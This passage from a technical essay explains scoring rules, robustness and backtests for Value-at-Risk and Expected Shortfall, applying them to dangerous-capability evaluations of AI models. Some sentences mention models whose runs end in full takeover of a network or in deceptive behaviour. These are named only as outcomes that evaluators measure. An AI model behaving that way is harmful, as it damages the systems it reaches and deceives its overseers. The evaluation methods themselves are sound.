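where 1{x > v} is 1 if the outcome exceeds v and 0 otherwise, and G₂ is the slope of H. The terms with G₁ are a score for VaR, equivalent to the pinball loss when G₁(x) = x. The terms with H and G₂ are a score for the mean of z, from the same family that Brehmer gives for ordinary means. Setting G₁ to zero and H(e) to log e gives the log score.

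The theorem says that such a score is strictly consistent for VaR and ES together under these conditions:

- G₁ is increasing or constant.
- H is strictly increasing and strictly concave, so G₂ is positive and falls as e rises.
- Every distribution in the class has a finite mean and a single α-quantile, and G₁(X) has a finite mean.

The reason for the conditions on G₁ and G₂ is clearest when G₁ is smooth and the outcomes are continuous. If the forecaster raises v slightly, the expected penalty changes at the rate

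(G₁′(v) + G₂(e)) × (F(v) − α)/(1 − α).

The second factor is negative below the quantile and positive above it. The conditions guarantee that the first factor is positive, so the quantile is the best value of v. Once v equals the quantile, the strict concavity of H makes ES the only best value of e.

Fissler and Ziegel also prove that, under further assumptions about smoothness and the variety of distributions, every strictly consistent score for the pair has essentially this form, apart from an added term that depends only on the outcome. An evaluator who wants a score that rewards honest reports of VaR and ES therefore has to choose from this family.

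The theorem applies to reports with e ≥ v, since ES is never below VaR. The argument for the log score works for any v and any positive e, but an evaluator should still reject a report with e below v, because no distribution has such a pair of figures.

Fissler and Ziegel work with the lower tail. Converting their formula to the upper tail means reversing the signs as usual, changing α to 1 − α, and replacing H(e) with −H(−e). Their constraint e ≤ v then becomes e ≥ v, and H must be concave instead of convex. Patton and colleagues also use the lower tail. The score they print is correct, but their 2017 text gives G₂(x) as 1/x. It should be −1/x, because G₂ has to be positive and x is negative there.

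### The correction of 2019

The original proof contained an error. Fissler and Ziegel (2019), in *Supplement to "Erratum"*, explain that the error affects a more general version of the theorem, in which G₁ may decrease if G₂ is large enough to compensate. In that version, the first factor in the rate above must be positive only for the pairs (v, e) that forecasters are allowed to report. The proof compared a false report with the true one through intermediate pairs, some of which could lie outside the allowed set.

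They give an example in which this makes the score fail. The outcome is always 0, so VaR and ES are both 0. In the sign convention used here, the true report has a penalty of −2, while a false report of −2 for VaR and 1.8 for ES has a much better penalty of about −11.6.

The correction adds a condition on the set of allowed reports. The set of all pairs with e ≥ v meets this condition, and so does the set of all pairs with e > 0. The theorem stated above therefore still holds, and the log score is still valid.

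### Choosing a joint score

The same report is best under every score in the family, but the scores penalize mistakes by different amounts. The ranking of two wrong forecasts can therefore depend on which score the evaluator uses, so the evaluator should announce the score before the outcomes are known.

The log score's main advantage is that changing units does not affect how forecasts compare. If an evaluator converts harm from dollars to thousands of dollars, every penalty changes by the same constant, so the differences between forecasts' penalties stay the same. Patton and colleagues prove that when VaR and ES are both positive (both negative in their convention), no other joint score has this property, apart from trivial variations such as the log score plus a constant. They chose this score partly because similar scores had made it easier to detect differences between forecasts of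 market volatility.

Moving the zero point does change the penalty for an error. If an evaluator added 100 to all of Model B's outcomes and to the reports, the penalty for overstating ES by 30 points would fall from 0.095 to 0.016. The log score measures errors in proportion to ES, so it suits outcomes with a natural zero, such as deaths, money or the rate of harmful answers.

It also has no best report when the ES is zero. If a model scores 0 in every run, the penalty for reporting a VaR of 0 keeps falling without limit as the reported ES, e, approaches zero. A forecaster who exploited this by reporting an ES of 0.001 at level 0.8 would receive a penalty of about 450,000 if a single run scored 90. A few cases like this could decide a whole comparison.

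Other choices of H avoid the unlimited reward, including the square root, which Nolde and Ziegel also consider. On a scale with a maximum, such as 0 to 100, the theorem also allows a quadratic score, with H(e) = 2Me − e², where M is any number above the maximum and forecasters must report an e below M. The score is then e² + 2(M − e)z, and when the VaR is correct, an error in ES adds exactly (e − ES)² to the expected score. The next table compares the three choices of H on Model A, with the VaR correctly reported as 0.

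| H(e) | Cost of reporting 25 instead of 50 | Cost of reporting 100 instead of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| log e | 0.307 | 0.193 |
| √e | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2Me − e² | 625 | 2,500 |

Only the ratios within each row can be compared between rows. The log score penalizes reporting half the true ES more than reporting double, the square-root score penalizes both equally, and the quadratic score penalizes doubling four times as much as halving. The log score is the natural choice for harms that range over several orders of magnitude. The quadratic score is safer for capability scores from 0 to 100, where many models may score 0 throughout, although it is more lenient towards a developer who reports half the true figure.

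Fissler and colleagues suggest a score that works for outcomes of either sign, with G₁(v) = v and G₂(e) = exp(−e) in the convention used here. It is reasonable for daily stock returns, which are small numbers. It would be a poor choice on a scale from 0 to 100, because at an ES of 50 the weight G₂ is about 2 × 10⁻²², so the score would depend almost entirely on the VaR forecast and hardly at all on the ES forecast. Dividing all outcomes by 100 first would solve this.

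### Acerbi and Szekely's quadratic score

Acerbi and Szekely (2014), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, proposed a joint score before Fissler and Ziegel had proved their theorem. With the signs changed and after division by 1 − α, it is

S(v, e; x) = e²/2 − ez + W[v²/2 + 1{x > v}(x² − v²)/(2(1 − α))],

where W is a number that the evaluator chooses. The term −ez rewards a higher z, which is the wrong direction, and the term with W has to outweigh it. In the rate at which the expected penalty changes with v, the first factor is now Wv − e. It is positive only if e is less than W times v.

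The score therefore needs the assumption that ES is below W times VaR. Acerbi and Szekely state it in this form because they report VaR and ES as positive numbers when there are losses. In Fissler and Ziegel's convention both figures are negative, so the condition becomes that ES must exceed W times VaR.

Acerbi and Szekely acknowledge that for any fixed W, some distribution will violate the condition, but they consider it easy in practice to choose a large enough W. That may be true for a bank's trading losses, but it is not true for a dangerous-capability evaluation in which most runs score 0. Model A has a VaR of 0 and an ES of 50, so no W is large enough. With W = 2, reporting the true values gives an average penalty of 2,850, while falsely reporting a VaR of 30 and an ES of 60 gives only 2,700.

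Even when the condition holds, a large W gives errors in VaR more weight relative to errors in ES. The score also requires the squares of tail outcomes to have a finite mean, which may not be true for harms with very rare, enormous values. The log score requires only that the outcomes themselves have a finite mean.

Acerbi and Szekely's original proof was incomplete because it showed only that the true report has a lower expected penalty than nearby reports, which left open whether a distant report could do better. Fissler and Ziegel filled this gap with a general theorem and confirmed the result for W above 1 in their 2019 correction. Smaller values of W are of no use when VaR is positive, because ES is never below VaR.

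### How researchers use the log score

Forecasters can use a joint score to fit a forecasting method as well as to judge it. Patton and colleagues wrote formulas that update VaR and ES each day in response to recent returns, then chose the parameters that minimised the average log score. They did not have to assume a shape for the whole distribution of returns. On daily returns from four international stock indices between 1990 and 2016, their new models forecast better than both standard volatility models and estimates from a moving window of past data.

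They also describe a link to likelihood, the usual basis for fitting statistical models. Taylor found that one of the joint scores corresponds to the negative log-likelihood of an asymmetric Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails that fall at different rates. Fitting VaR and ES with that score is therefore the same calculation as fitting this distribution by maximum likelihood, even if the outcomes don't follow it.

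*A dynamic factor semiparametric model for VaR and expected shortfall* (2026) uses the log score to compare forecasting models in finance and describes it as widely used. The mathematics does not depend on markets, so it applies unchanged to dangerous-capability evaluations. However, the experience of which scores work well in practice comes from thousands of daily returns rather than a few dozen test runs.

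### Averages of several tail means

An evaluator who does not want to pick a single level can use a weighted average of ES at several levels, which gives extra weight to the most extreme outcomes. Fissler and Ziegel prove that such an average can be scored if the forecaster also reports the quantile at each level. For two levels, the forecaster therefore reports three numbers, the average and two quantiles.

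The argument for the log score extends to a weighted average of ES at several levels. We compute a separate z for each level from the quantile reported for that level, then use the weighted average of these z values in place of the single z. The true quantile at each level minimises the mean of that level's z, and the best e is the weighted average of the ES figures.

For example, take the plain average of ES at levels 0.8 and 0.9. Model A's worst two runs average 50 and its worst run scores 90, so its figure is 70. Model B's worst two runs both score 50, so its figure is 50. The average therefore separates two models that have the same ES at level 0.8. For Model A, the forecaster would report quantiles of 0 and 10 along with the 70.

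Fissler and Ziegel believe that if such an average puts any weight on the worst possible outcome itself, no finite list of numbers reported alongside it would make it scorable for any interesting class of distributions.

### Other measures applied within the tail

ES is the mean of the tail, and the mean is elicitable. Fissler, Liu and colleagues asked whether other elicitable statistics also become scorable when an evaluator applies them only to the tail and asks for the quantile as well. They found a general construction. Let S*(e, x) be a strictly consistent score for the statistic on a whole distribution. The joint score is

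S(v, e; x) = 1{x > v} S*(e, x) + (1{x ≤ v} − α) S*(e, v).

The first term applies the ordinary score to outcomes above the reported quantile. The second is a correction that stops the forecaster from gaining by moving the quantile. The construction works if S*(e, x) always rises with x. The score log e + x/e − 1 for the mean has this property, and putting it into the formula gives 1 − α times the joint log score. Squared error lacks this property because it falls as x approaches e from below.

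Adding a function of the outcome alone can fix some scores that fail the requirement, and it does not change the best report. Fissler, Liu and colleagues use this to show that the tail version of an expectile is scorable together with the quantile. An expectile generalises the mean by giving different weights to outcomes above and below it. They also extend the construction to the part of a distribution between two quantiles. For example, a forecaster can report the mean of outcomes between the 0.90 and 0.99 quantiles, but must report both quantiles with it.

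They also treat VaR as an interval when several quantiles exist, and count every number in it as correct. With this definition, joint scores for VaR and ES are strictly consistent for all distributions with a finite mean, including Models A and B, so the quantile no longer has to be unique.

Conversely, if a tail measure is scorable together with the quantile, the statistic behind it must be elicitable on its own, at least for distributions with a lower bound. Variance is not elicitable, so the variance of the tail is not scorable with the quantile alone. Fissler, Liu and colleagues regard it as a hard open question whether a statistic that needs k reports for a whole distribution always needs at most k + 1 for the tail.

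The construction does not cover cases where one variable defines the tail and a different variable is measured within it. In finance, CoVaR is a quantile of one loss given that another loss is in its tail, for example a quantile of the banking system's losses when a particular bank is in trouble. Fissler, Liu and colleagues cite a proof that CoVaR is generally not scorable together with the VaR of the loss that defines the tail, even though the pair passes the mixture test. A developer would face the same obstacle in reporting a quantile of the damage done in the runs where a model was most deceptive.

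## Other tail measures and what each leaves out

Reporting VaR and ES together takes two numbers. A developer may prefer a single number, or a more direct measure, such as the probability that an attack succeeds. Each alternative leaves something out. The measures also differ in whether an evaluator can score each on its own and in how they behave when harms are added together.

Adding harms is different from mixing distributions. An evaluator adds harms when the concern is total damage, such as the combined losses from two deployments of a model in the same year. A risk measure is subadditive if its figure for the total is never higher than the sum of the separate figures. Emmer and colleagues list subadditivity as one of four conditions for a "coherent" risk measure. The other three require that a loss at least as large as another in every case never gets a lower figure, that adding a fixed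 amount to every loss adds the same amount to the figure, and that doubling every loss doubles the figure.

| Measure | Scorable alone? | Subadditive? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | Yes | No | How bad outcomes are beyond it |
| ES | No, needs VaR | Yes | How outcomes vary within the tail |
| Range VaR | No, needs two quantiles | No | The most extreme outcomes |
| Expectile (level ½ or above) | Yes | Yes | Where the tail begins |
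| Probability of exceeding a threshold | Yes | No | How far outcomes are from the threshold |
| Expected best of k attempts | Only on k attempts together | Yes | How often the best result occurs |
| Maximum possible outcome | No | Yes | How likely the maximum is |
| Tail index | No | Does not apply | The size of typical tail losses |

### When VaR understates a total

Suppose two independent deployments each have a 4% chance of causing a loss of 100 and otherwise cause none. At level 0.95, each has a VaR of 0, because 96% of outcomes are 0. The chance that at least one causes a loss is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which exceeds 5%, so the VaR of the total is 100. A rule that approved only deployments with a VaR of 0 would therefore approve each one separately but reject the two combined.

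ES avoids this. Each deployment has an ES of 0.04 × 100/0.05 = 80. The worst 5% of totals consist of a 0.16% chance of 200 and a 4.84% chance of 100, which average 103.2, well below the summed ES of 160. A firm can add its units' ES figures to get an upper limit on its overall risk. Emmer and colleagues point out that adding the units' VaRs does not give such a limit.

VaR is subadditive at levels above 0.5 for normally distributed losses and some related families. For independent losses with heavy tails, whether it is subadditive depends on the tail index β, which describes how fast large losses become rare, with P(X > x) falling roughly in proportion to x^−β. Emmer and colleagues cite a proof that, as the level approaches 1, VaR is subadditive for such losses only if β is at least 1. For example, if P(X > x) = x^−0.5 for x above 1, so that β = 0.5, the VaR of one loss at level 0.99 is 10,000,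 but the VaR of the sum of two independent losses is about 40,000, twice the sum of their separate VaRs.

ES is infinite in this example, so it doesn't help. Fissler, Liu and colleagues note that ES is finite only if the positive part of the loss has a finite mean, which requires β above 1 for tails of this kind. ES could plausibly be infinite for harm counted in lives or money.

### Is ES too sensitive to extreme values?

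The main statistical argument for VaR over ES comes from Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*. They took 1,000 loss scenarios for a bank's derivatives portfolio and measured how much VaR and ES changed when they added one more loss. At level 0.99, the portfolio's VaR was $8.887 million and its ES was $9.291 million before the addition. Once the added loss passed a certain size, making it larger had no further effect on VaR, while the effect on ES kept growing in proportion to the loss.

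By their formula, in the notation used here, adding an outcome x to n existing ones changes ES by about (z − ES)/n, where z is the adjusted outcome from the joint score, VaR + (x − VaR)₊/(1 − α). For the bank's data, an extra loss of $20 million would raise ES by about 12%, and an extra loss of $200 million would triple it.

Cont and colleagues also prove that subadditivity and robustness conflict. They call an estimate robust if small changes to the distribution of losses have only a small effect on it, where "small changes" include moving a tiny share of outcomes arbitrarily far. An average over a range of quantiles is robust only if it gives no weight to the quantiles nearest the extremes. It is subadditive only if it never gives a worse quantile less weight than a better one, so no average can be both robust and subadditive.

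Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, reply that this test is wrong for measuring risk. Two distributions can count as close under it and still have very different tails, so a measure that passes must be nearly insensitive to the tail, and even the ordinary mean fails. They propose an index of robustness from zero to infinity, so that one can compare how robust measures are and see how much tail sensitivity is lost with each.

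Emmer and colleagues add that very large losses in finance and insurance are real, not measurement errors. Insurers may record large claims more accurately than small ones. They also observe that ES often draws on more data than VaR. In a simulation of 100,000 losses, ES at level 0.99 uses the worst 1,000, while VaR depends on the few losses near a single rank.

The reply seems right for dangerous-capability evaluations, where a run that ends in full takeover of a network is usually the most important result. But graders make mistakes, and one wrongly graded run can change ES a lot, so an evaluator who reports ES should read the transcripts of the runs in the tail.

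VaR can also be less stable than its reputation suggests. Cont and colleagues prove that it is robust only where the quantile is unique, and evaluation scores often have large gaps between them. At level 0.9, Model A (eight runs at 0, one at 10 and one at 90) has a VaR of 10 and an ES of 90. If one of the zeros had been another 90, VaR would jump to 90 and ES would not change. If an analyst instead estimates VaR by fitting a normal distribution, the effect of an extreme loss grows with the square of its size.

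*A note on the statistical robustness of risk measures* (2017) concludes that there is still no general theory of robustness. Regulators have not agreed on one measure. According to Wang's *Robustness issues on risk measures*, insurers use VaR under the European Union's Solvency II rules but ES under the Swiss equivalent.

### Range VaR

Cont and colleagues suggest a compromise, which later authors call range value-at-risk. It averages the quantiles between two levels, such as 0.95 and 0.99, so it leaves out the worst 1% of outcomes. This makes it robust, and finite even when the mean is infinite. For the loss with β = 0.5 above, it is 2,000.

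Range VaR is not subadditive. Averaging the quantiles from 0.90 to 0.95 gives 0 for each of the two deployments above but 56.8 for their total.

With a handful of test runs, trimming less than one observation can noticeably change the estimate. Averaging Model A's quantiles from 0.80 to 0.95 trims half a run and gives 36.7, compared with the ordinary ES of 50. Cont and colleagues remark that the estimate is indistinguishable from ordinary ES when the trimmed share is smaller than one observation, which may be true for a bank with many losses in the tail.

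Trimming is hard to justify when the evaluation is meant to measure the most extreme outcomes. It makes more sense when evaluators know that the top of the distribution is mostly errors, but then they could correct the errors instead.

### Expectiles

An expectile balances the outcomes above it against those below it. The expectile at level τ is the number e for which

τ E(X − e)₊ = (1 − τ) E(e − X)₊.

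To elicit an expectile at level τ, an evaluator penalizes a report e by τ(x − e)² when the outcome x is above it and by (1 − τ)(e − x)² when x is below it. At τ = 0.5, the expectile is the mean. At τ = 0.95, the average shortfall below the expectile is 19 times the average excess above it.

Expectiles at levels of 0.5 and above are both coherent and elicitable. According to Emmer and colleagues, Ziegel proved that no other coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of losses is elicitable. Anyone who wants a coherent figure that can be scored alone therefore has to use an expectile. More measures are available if the figure need not double when every loss doubles, and Ince and colleagues show how to construct such measures from their scoring functions.

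Expectiles, however, are hard to interpret. At τ = 0.95, Model A's expectile is 61.4 and Model B's (eight runs at 40 and two at 50) is 48.3. Neither figure measures how often bad outcomes occur or how bad the worst ones are on average. Expectiles also depend on the safe runs. If Model B's eight lower runs scored 0 instead of 40, its expectile would fall to 41.3, although its two worst runs would be just as dangerous and its ES at level 0.8 would still be 50.

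Expectiles can also show a diversification benefit that does not exist. Suppose a model causes a loss of 100 to one company in the worst 10% of runs, and in the worst 1% of runs causes another 100 to a second company. The second loss never happens without the first, so neither offsets the other. The separate expectiles at 0.95 are 67.9 and 16.1, a sum of 84.0, but the expectile of the total loss is only 74.6. ES is 100 and 20 for the separate losses and 120 for the total. Partly for this reason, Emmer and colleagues find too little evidence to justify replacing ES with expectiles in general.

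### The probability of exceeding a threshold

Safety decisions often depend on whether a model can reach a fixed level of harm, h. The natural measure is then P(X > h), the share of outcomes above h. This is the mean of a variable that equals 1 when the outcome exceeds h and 0 otherwise, so squared error elicits it.

The probability of exceeding a threshold h carries much the same information as VaR, since VaR at level α is at or below h exactly when that probability is at most 1 − α. Fixing h in advance suits cases where the threshold has a clear meaning, such as full takeover of a network. It also makes results easy to combine, because the probability for a pool of tasks is the weighted average of the probabilities for its parts. A reader who expects a different mix of tasks can recompute the pooled probability with new weights, which is not possible from separate VaR or ES figures.

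The probability of exceeding a threshold leaves out how far an outcome falls above or below it. With a threshold of 80, Model B's probability is zero, and it would still be zero if all its runs scored 79. Probabilities for separate deployments can also understate the risk from their combined losses. If two deployments each always cause a loss of 60, each has a zero probability of exceeding 80, but their total of 120 always exceeds it.

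Comparing forecasts of rare events also requires a lot of data. If one forecast gives the true probability of 1 in 1,000 and another gives 2 in 1,000, their expected squared errors differ by one millionth. It would take about 16,000 outcomes for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

### The expected best of k attempts

An attacker who can try several times cares about the best result. If k attempts are independent, the probability that all of them are at or below x is F(x)^k. The quantile of the best result at level p is therefore the quantile of a single attempt at level p^(1/k). Averaging over p and changing variables gives

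E[best of k] = ∫ VaR_u · k u^(k−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

This is a weighted average of all the quantiles, with more weight on the worse ones. For k = 10, the worst 5% of outcomes get 40% of the weight. Because the weights keep rising all the way to the worst quantile, the measure meets Cont and colleagues' condition for subadditivity. However, like ES, it is sensitive to extreme values and is infinite when the mean is infinite.

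| Attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 42 |
| 5 | 39.5 | 46.7 |
| 10 | 61.0 | 48.9 |
| 100 | 90.0 | 50.0 |

Model B looks more dangerous for up to six attempts, and Model A from seven onwards. A figure for only one k would hide this, so an evaluator should choose k to match the number of attempts a realistic attacker could make, or report figures for several values of k. The figures also apply only if the attacker can recognise the best attempt. That is easy for a network intrusion but may be hard for a novice choosing among ten laboratory protocols.

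No scoring rule based on single outcomes can elicit the expected best of k attempts when k is two or more. For evaluation scores that start at 0, the expected best is the area under 1 − F(x)^k, where F is the cumulative distribution of scores. Because k is above 1, this area is larger for a mixture of two different distributions than the average of their separate areas. If two models have different score distributions but the same expected best, their mixture therefore has a higher expected best, so the measure fails the mixture test.

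The problem disappears if the evaluator observes k attempts together. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) studies penalties that depend on several outcomes at once, treating the whole group as a single draw. The best score in the group is then a single outcome, and squared error against it elicits its mean. The figures of 39.5 and 46.7 for five attempts came out too low as forecasts of ES when the evaluator scored them against batches of five runs, but they are exactly right as forecasts of the mean best score in five attempts.

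An evaluator with 100 runs can average the best score over every possible set of ten runs. This estimate has the same expected value as averaging the best scores from ten separate groups of ten, but it is less noisy.

A forecaster has to state what the attempts in a group share. Suppose a developer will release Model A or Model B with equal probability. If all ten attempts use the released model, the expected best score is 55.0, the average of the two models' expected bests (61.0 and 48.9). If the model were drawn again for each attempt, the expected best would be 64.1. The same question arises when an evaluator pools tasks, because ten attempts at one task differ from one attempt at each of ten tasks.

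Repeated attempts under the same conditions are easy to arrange in a test but rare outside one. *Multi-Observation Regression* (Frongillo, Mehta and colleagues, 2018) finds that when each set of conditions occurs only once, the average penalty is not well defined. The paper proposes four algorithms for this case. Two have statistical guarantees, but the other two performed better in practice.

### The maximum and the tail index

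No scoring function elicits the maximum, the worst outcome that a model could possibly produce. The mixture test can't show this, because a mixture of two models with the same maximum also has that maximum. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) therefore used a different argument in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*.

No score is strictly consistent for the maximum. Suppose one were, and compare the reports 50 and 90. The report of 50 would have the lower expected penalty for Model B, whose maximum is 50, and the report of 90 would have the lower one for Model A, whose maximum is 90. For a mixture of the two models, the difference between the reports' expected penalties is a weighted average of the differences for each model. If Model A's share is small enough, the report of 50 therefore has the lower expected penalty, even though the mixture's maximum is 90 however small that share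 is.

The same argument applies to the tail index, because a mixture of two heavy-tailed distributions takes on the heavier tail. Unlike ES, neither statistic becomes scorable when the forecaster reports other numbers with it. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that no finite list is enough, provided that each number on the list is elicitable by itself and changes smoothly as one distribution is mixed into another. (If the scale has a top score that some model can reach, such as 100, the proof needs a further condition on the values that the listed numbers can take.)

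Asking for the whole distribution does not solve the problem either. Suppose Model B had an additional 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring 100, and a forecaster left this out. The reported maximum would be wrong by 50 points. A common score for whole distributions, the continuous ranked probability score, takes the squared gap at every threshold between the forecast probability and what happened, and adds these up. The omission would raise its expected value by only 0.00006, from about 1.655. Brehmer and Strokorb show that under every proper scoring rule, forecasts with very different maxima or tail indices can have almost the same expected score.

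*Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the warning for machine-learning models that predict whole distributions and adds that rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

Brehmer and Strokorb do not think this makes the tail index useless. Analysts mostly use the index to extrapolate to a high quantile or an ES, so an evaluator can score the extrapolated VaR and ES instead of the index.

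## Testing a tail forecast and ranking rival forecasts

Once the outcomes are known, an evaluator may want to know whether a reported VaR and ES are compatible with them. This question is about calibration and concerns one forecast at a time. An evaluator with two forecasts may also want to know which did better, and only this comparison requires elicitability. The dispute over backtesting ES arose because many people confused the two questions.

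### Checking calibration

An identification function takes a report and an outcome, and its average is zero exactly when the report is right. Nolde and Ziegel use one with two parts for VaR and ES. With v and e as the reported VaR and ES, and z = v + (x − v)₊/(1 − α) as the adjusted outcome from the joint score, the parts are

V₁ = (1 − α) − 1{x > v}

V₂ = z − e.

V₁ compares the expected share of outcomes above the reported VaR with the actual share. A negative average means too many outcomes exceeded the reported VaR, so it was too low. V₂ averages zero for a correct report because the mean of z is ES when v is the true quantile.

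If v is wrong, the mean of z is higher than ES, so V₂ averages more than ES − e. A developer therefore cannot hide an understated ES by misreporting VaR, but a correct ES can look too low if the VaR reported with it is wrong.

Model A (eight runs at 0, one at 10 and one at 90) has a true VaR of 0 and a true ES of 50 at level 0.8. If a developer reports a VaR of 0 and an ES of 25, V₁ averages zero and V₂ averages 25. To judge whether such a gap could be chance, the evaluator divides the average by its standard error. The values of z for Model A have a standard deviation of 134, so the evaluator needs about 80 runs for an even chance of detecting this understatement with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

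A forecast can be correct on average across a pool of models but wrong for each model in it. For an equal mixture of Model A and Model B, where Model B has eight runs at 40 and two at 50, a VaR of 40 and an ES of 57.5 are correct, and V₂ averages zero over the pool. But V₂ averages 7.5 on Model A's runs and −7.5 on Model B's, so a forecaster who knew which model was running should have done better. Nolde and Ziegel call a forecast conditionally calibrated if V₁ and V₂ both average zero given everything known beforehand. They test this by multiplying V₁ and V₂ by quantities known in advance, such as the forecast itself, and checking that the products also average zero. The result depends on which quantities the evaluator picks, and Nolde and Ziegel found no general rule for picking them.

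### How regulators test banks

Bank regulators have long checked VaR by counting exceptions, the days on which the loss exceeds the reported figure. A correct forecast of VaR at level 0.99 produces an average of 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days. Up to four exceptions put the bank in a green zone, five to nine in a yellow zone, and ten or more in a red zone. A correct forecast has an 89% chance of a green result, but a bank with twice the expected rate of exceptions still has a 44% chance of one.

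The count ignores how large the exceptions are, the weakness of VaR that ES was meant to fix. In October 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets the international standards, proposed calculating capital from ES but continuing to backtest VaR. The trade magazine Risk noted in December 2014 that this leaves the tail untested, and that regulators admitted it looked odd. The 2019 Basel rules still used ES for capital and VaR for backtesting.

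Counting exceptions at several levels at once is a partial remedy. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) presents this as an implicit test of ES, because an average of several high quantiles approximates the tail mean. The counts still don't measure how far losses go beyond the highest level.

### The dispute over ES

In March 2013 *Risk* reported, on the word of a prominent analyst, that ES, the proposed replacement for VaR, could not be backtested because it is not elicitable and so no score could be used to check it. Acerbi and Szekely replied in 2014 that elicitability matters for choosing between models but is irrelevant to validating one. They added that variance is not elicitable either, and that regulators had never used the elicitability of VaR when they tested it. Counting exceptions works because an exception is a yes-or-no event with a known probability.

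They also offered three tests. In the notation used here, with T outcomes, the first two are

Z₁ = 1 − (average of x/e over the outcomes above v)

Z₂ = 1 − (sum of x/e over the outcomes above v) / (T(1 − α)).

Z₁ and Z₂ both average zero when the forecast is right, and a negative value suggests that the forecast ES was too low. Z₁ measures only the size of the exceptions, so an evaluator has to check their number separately. Z₂ reflects both number and size. The third test, Z₃, re-estimates ES from the rank of each outcome within its forecast distribution, so it needs the whole distribution for each day.

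Acerbi and Szekely compared the tests with the exception count on simulated series of 250 days. The outcomes followed Student-t distributions, which have heavier tails when they have fewer degrees of freedom. The next table gives the chance of detecting an understated ES when the chance of a false alarm is a little over 4%.

| Error in the forecast | True ES compared with forecast | Z₁ | Z₂ | Z₃ | VaR exceptions |
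|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every outcome larger by the same factor | 22% higher | n/a | 52% | 25% | 37% |
| Heavier tail, same variance | 23% higher | n/a | 12% | 49% | 12% |
| Heavier tail, same VaR at 0.975 | 62% higher | 92% | 39% | 80% | 34% |

No test is best in every case. Z₂ does well when all outcomes are larger than forecast, but badly when only the far tail is wrong. It is practical because its rejection thresholds hardly depend on the shape of the distribution. With 250 days and a tail share of 2.5%, a threshold of −0.7 gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%, and −1.8 gives about 0.01%, unless the tails are extremely heavy. With these thresholds, the evaluator needs to store only the reported ES and the size of any exception. They would not apply to a capability evaluation with 20 runs and many scores of 0, so the evaluator would have to simulate new ones.

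Z₂ can also miss an understated ES. Acerbi and Szekely prove that it averages below zero when ES is understated, provided that the reported VaR is correct or too low. Suppose a developer reports 45 for both of Model A's figures. Only the run at 90 counts as an exception, and Z₂ averages 1 − 0.1 × 90/(0.2 × 45) = 0, as if the ES were right. V₂ averages 22.5 for the same report, which reveals the understatement. V₂ therefore seems the safer basis for a test when the forecaster has an interest in the result.

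Fissler and colleagues granted in 2015 that elicitability is not relevant to testing whether a forecast is correct, but they argued that a regulator needs more than such a test. A bank whose model fails must fall back on a standard method, which might fail too, or be worse. Passing is also weak evidence, because failing to reject a forecast does not prove it right.

They illustrated this with a simulation in which the mean of each day's return varies. One forecaster sees the mean before forecasting, and another knows only the overall distribution of returns. When the informed forecaster was the bank and the uninformed one was the regulator's standard, all the tests gave similar results, with green rates between 87% and 94% over 250 days. When the roles were swapped, the traditional tests still tended to accept the bank's uninformed forecasts. For VaR, this is because losses exceed the uninformed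 forecast on the intended 1% of days, so counting exceptions cannot distinguish it from the better forecast, but comparing scores can.

Acerbi and Szekely were right that the 2011 theorem does not prevent anyone from testing ES forecasts, but their tests do not show that ES can be tested alone. Z₁ and Z₂ need the reported VaR, and Z₃ needs the whole distribution. Their later paper, *General properties of backtestable statistics* (2017), defines a backtest as an expression that involves only the statistic and the outcome, averages zero when the reported statistic is correct, and always moves in one direction as the reported statistic rises. ES has no such backtest. Tests that seem to do without VaR get the quantile some other way. *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting* (2018), for example, presents one version that needs VaR forecasts and is formally a joint test, and other versions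 that estimate the quantile from the data.

Fissler and colleagues showed that ranking forecasts requires a consistent score. They did not argue that this makes ES a worse regulatory measure than VaR, since ES can be ranked when it is reported with VaR. The original objection therefore has little force for someone who reports both figures, whether the aim is testing or ranking.

### Comparing two forecasts

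To compare a developer's forecast with a benchmark, the evaluator computes the joint penalty of each on every outcome and subtracts the benchmark's penalty from the developer's. Let d̄ be the average of these n differences and s their standard deviation. The test statistic is

T = d̄ / (s/√n).

This is a Diebold–Mariano test, which economists have used since 1995. If the forecasts are equally good and there are many independent outcomes, T roughly follows a standard normal distribution. Outcomes on successive market days depend on one another, and outcomes from several runs on one task may too. The test then needs a standard error that accounts for this dependence in place of s/√n.

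Fissler and colleagues sort the result into three zones, which Nolde and Ziegel also use. At the 5% level the zones are as follows.

| T | Zone | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1.645 | Green | The developer's forecast is better than the benchmark |
| −1.645 to 1.645 | Yellow | The outcomes do not settle it |
| Above 1.645 | Red | The developer's forecast is worse than the benchmark |

Who carries the burden of proof depends on whether a yellow result passes. If only red fails, the regulator has to show that the developer's forecast is inferior, so a developer with little data will usually pass. Under the stricter rule, where only green passes, the developer has to show that its forecast is superior. Fissler and colleagues compare this rule to drug regulation, where a trial showing superiority is the most convincing evidence that a medicine works.

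The stricter rule is unreliable with only a few runs. Suppose a developer reports a VaR of 0 and an ES of 25 for Model A, and an independent evaluator reports the true figures of 0 and 50. Under the log score, the developer's penalty is higher by 0.307 on average, but the differences have a standard deviation of 2.68, so an even chance of a red result requires about 200 runs. With ten runs, the developer's understated forecast lands in the red zone only about 2% of the time. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten scores 90, in which case the differences nearly all favour the developer and vary little, so T is strongly negative and the forecast lands in the green zone. The normal approximation fails here because nearly all the information comes from rare runs. An evaluator should therefore simulate the test on plausible distributions before relying on the zones.

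### What Nolde and Ziegel found

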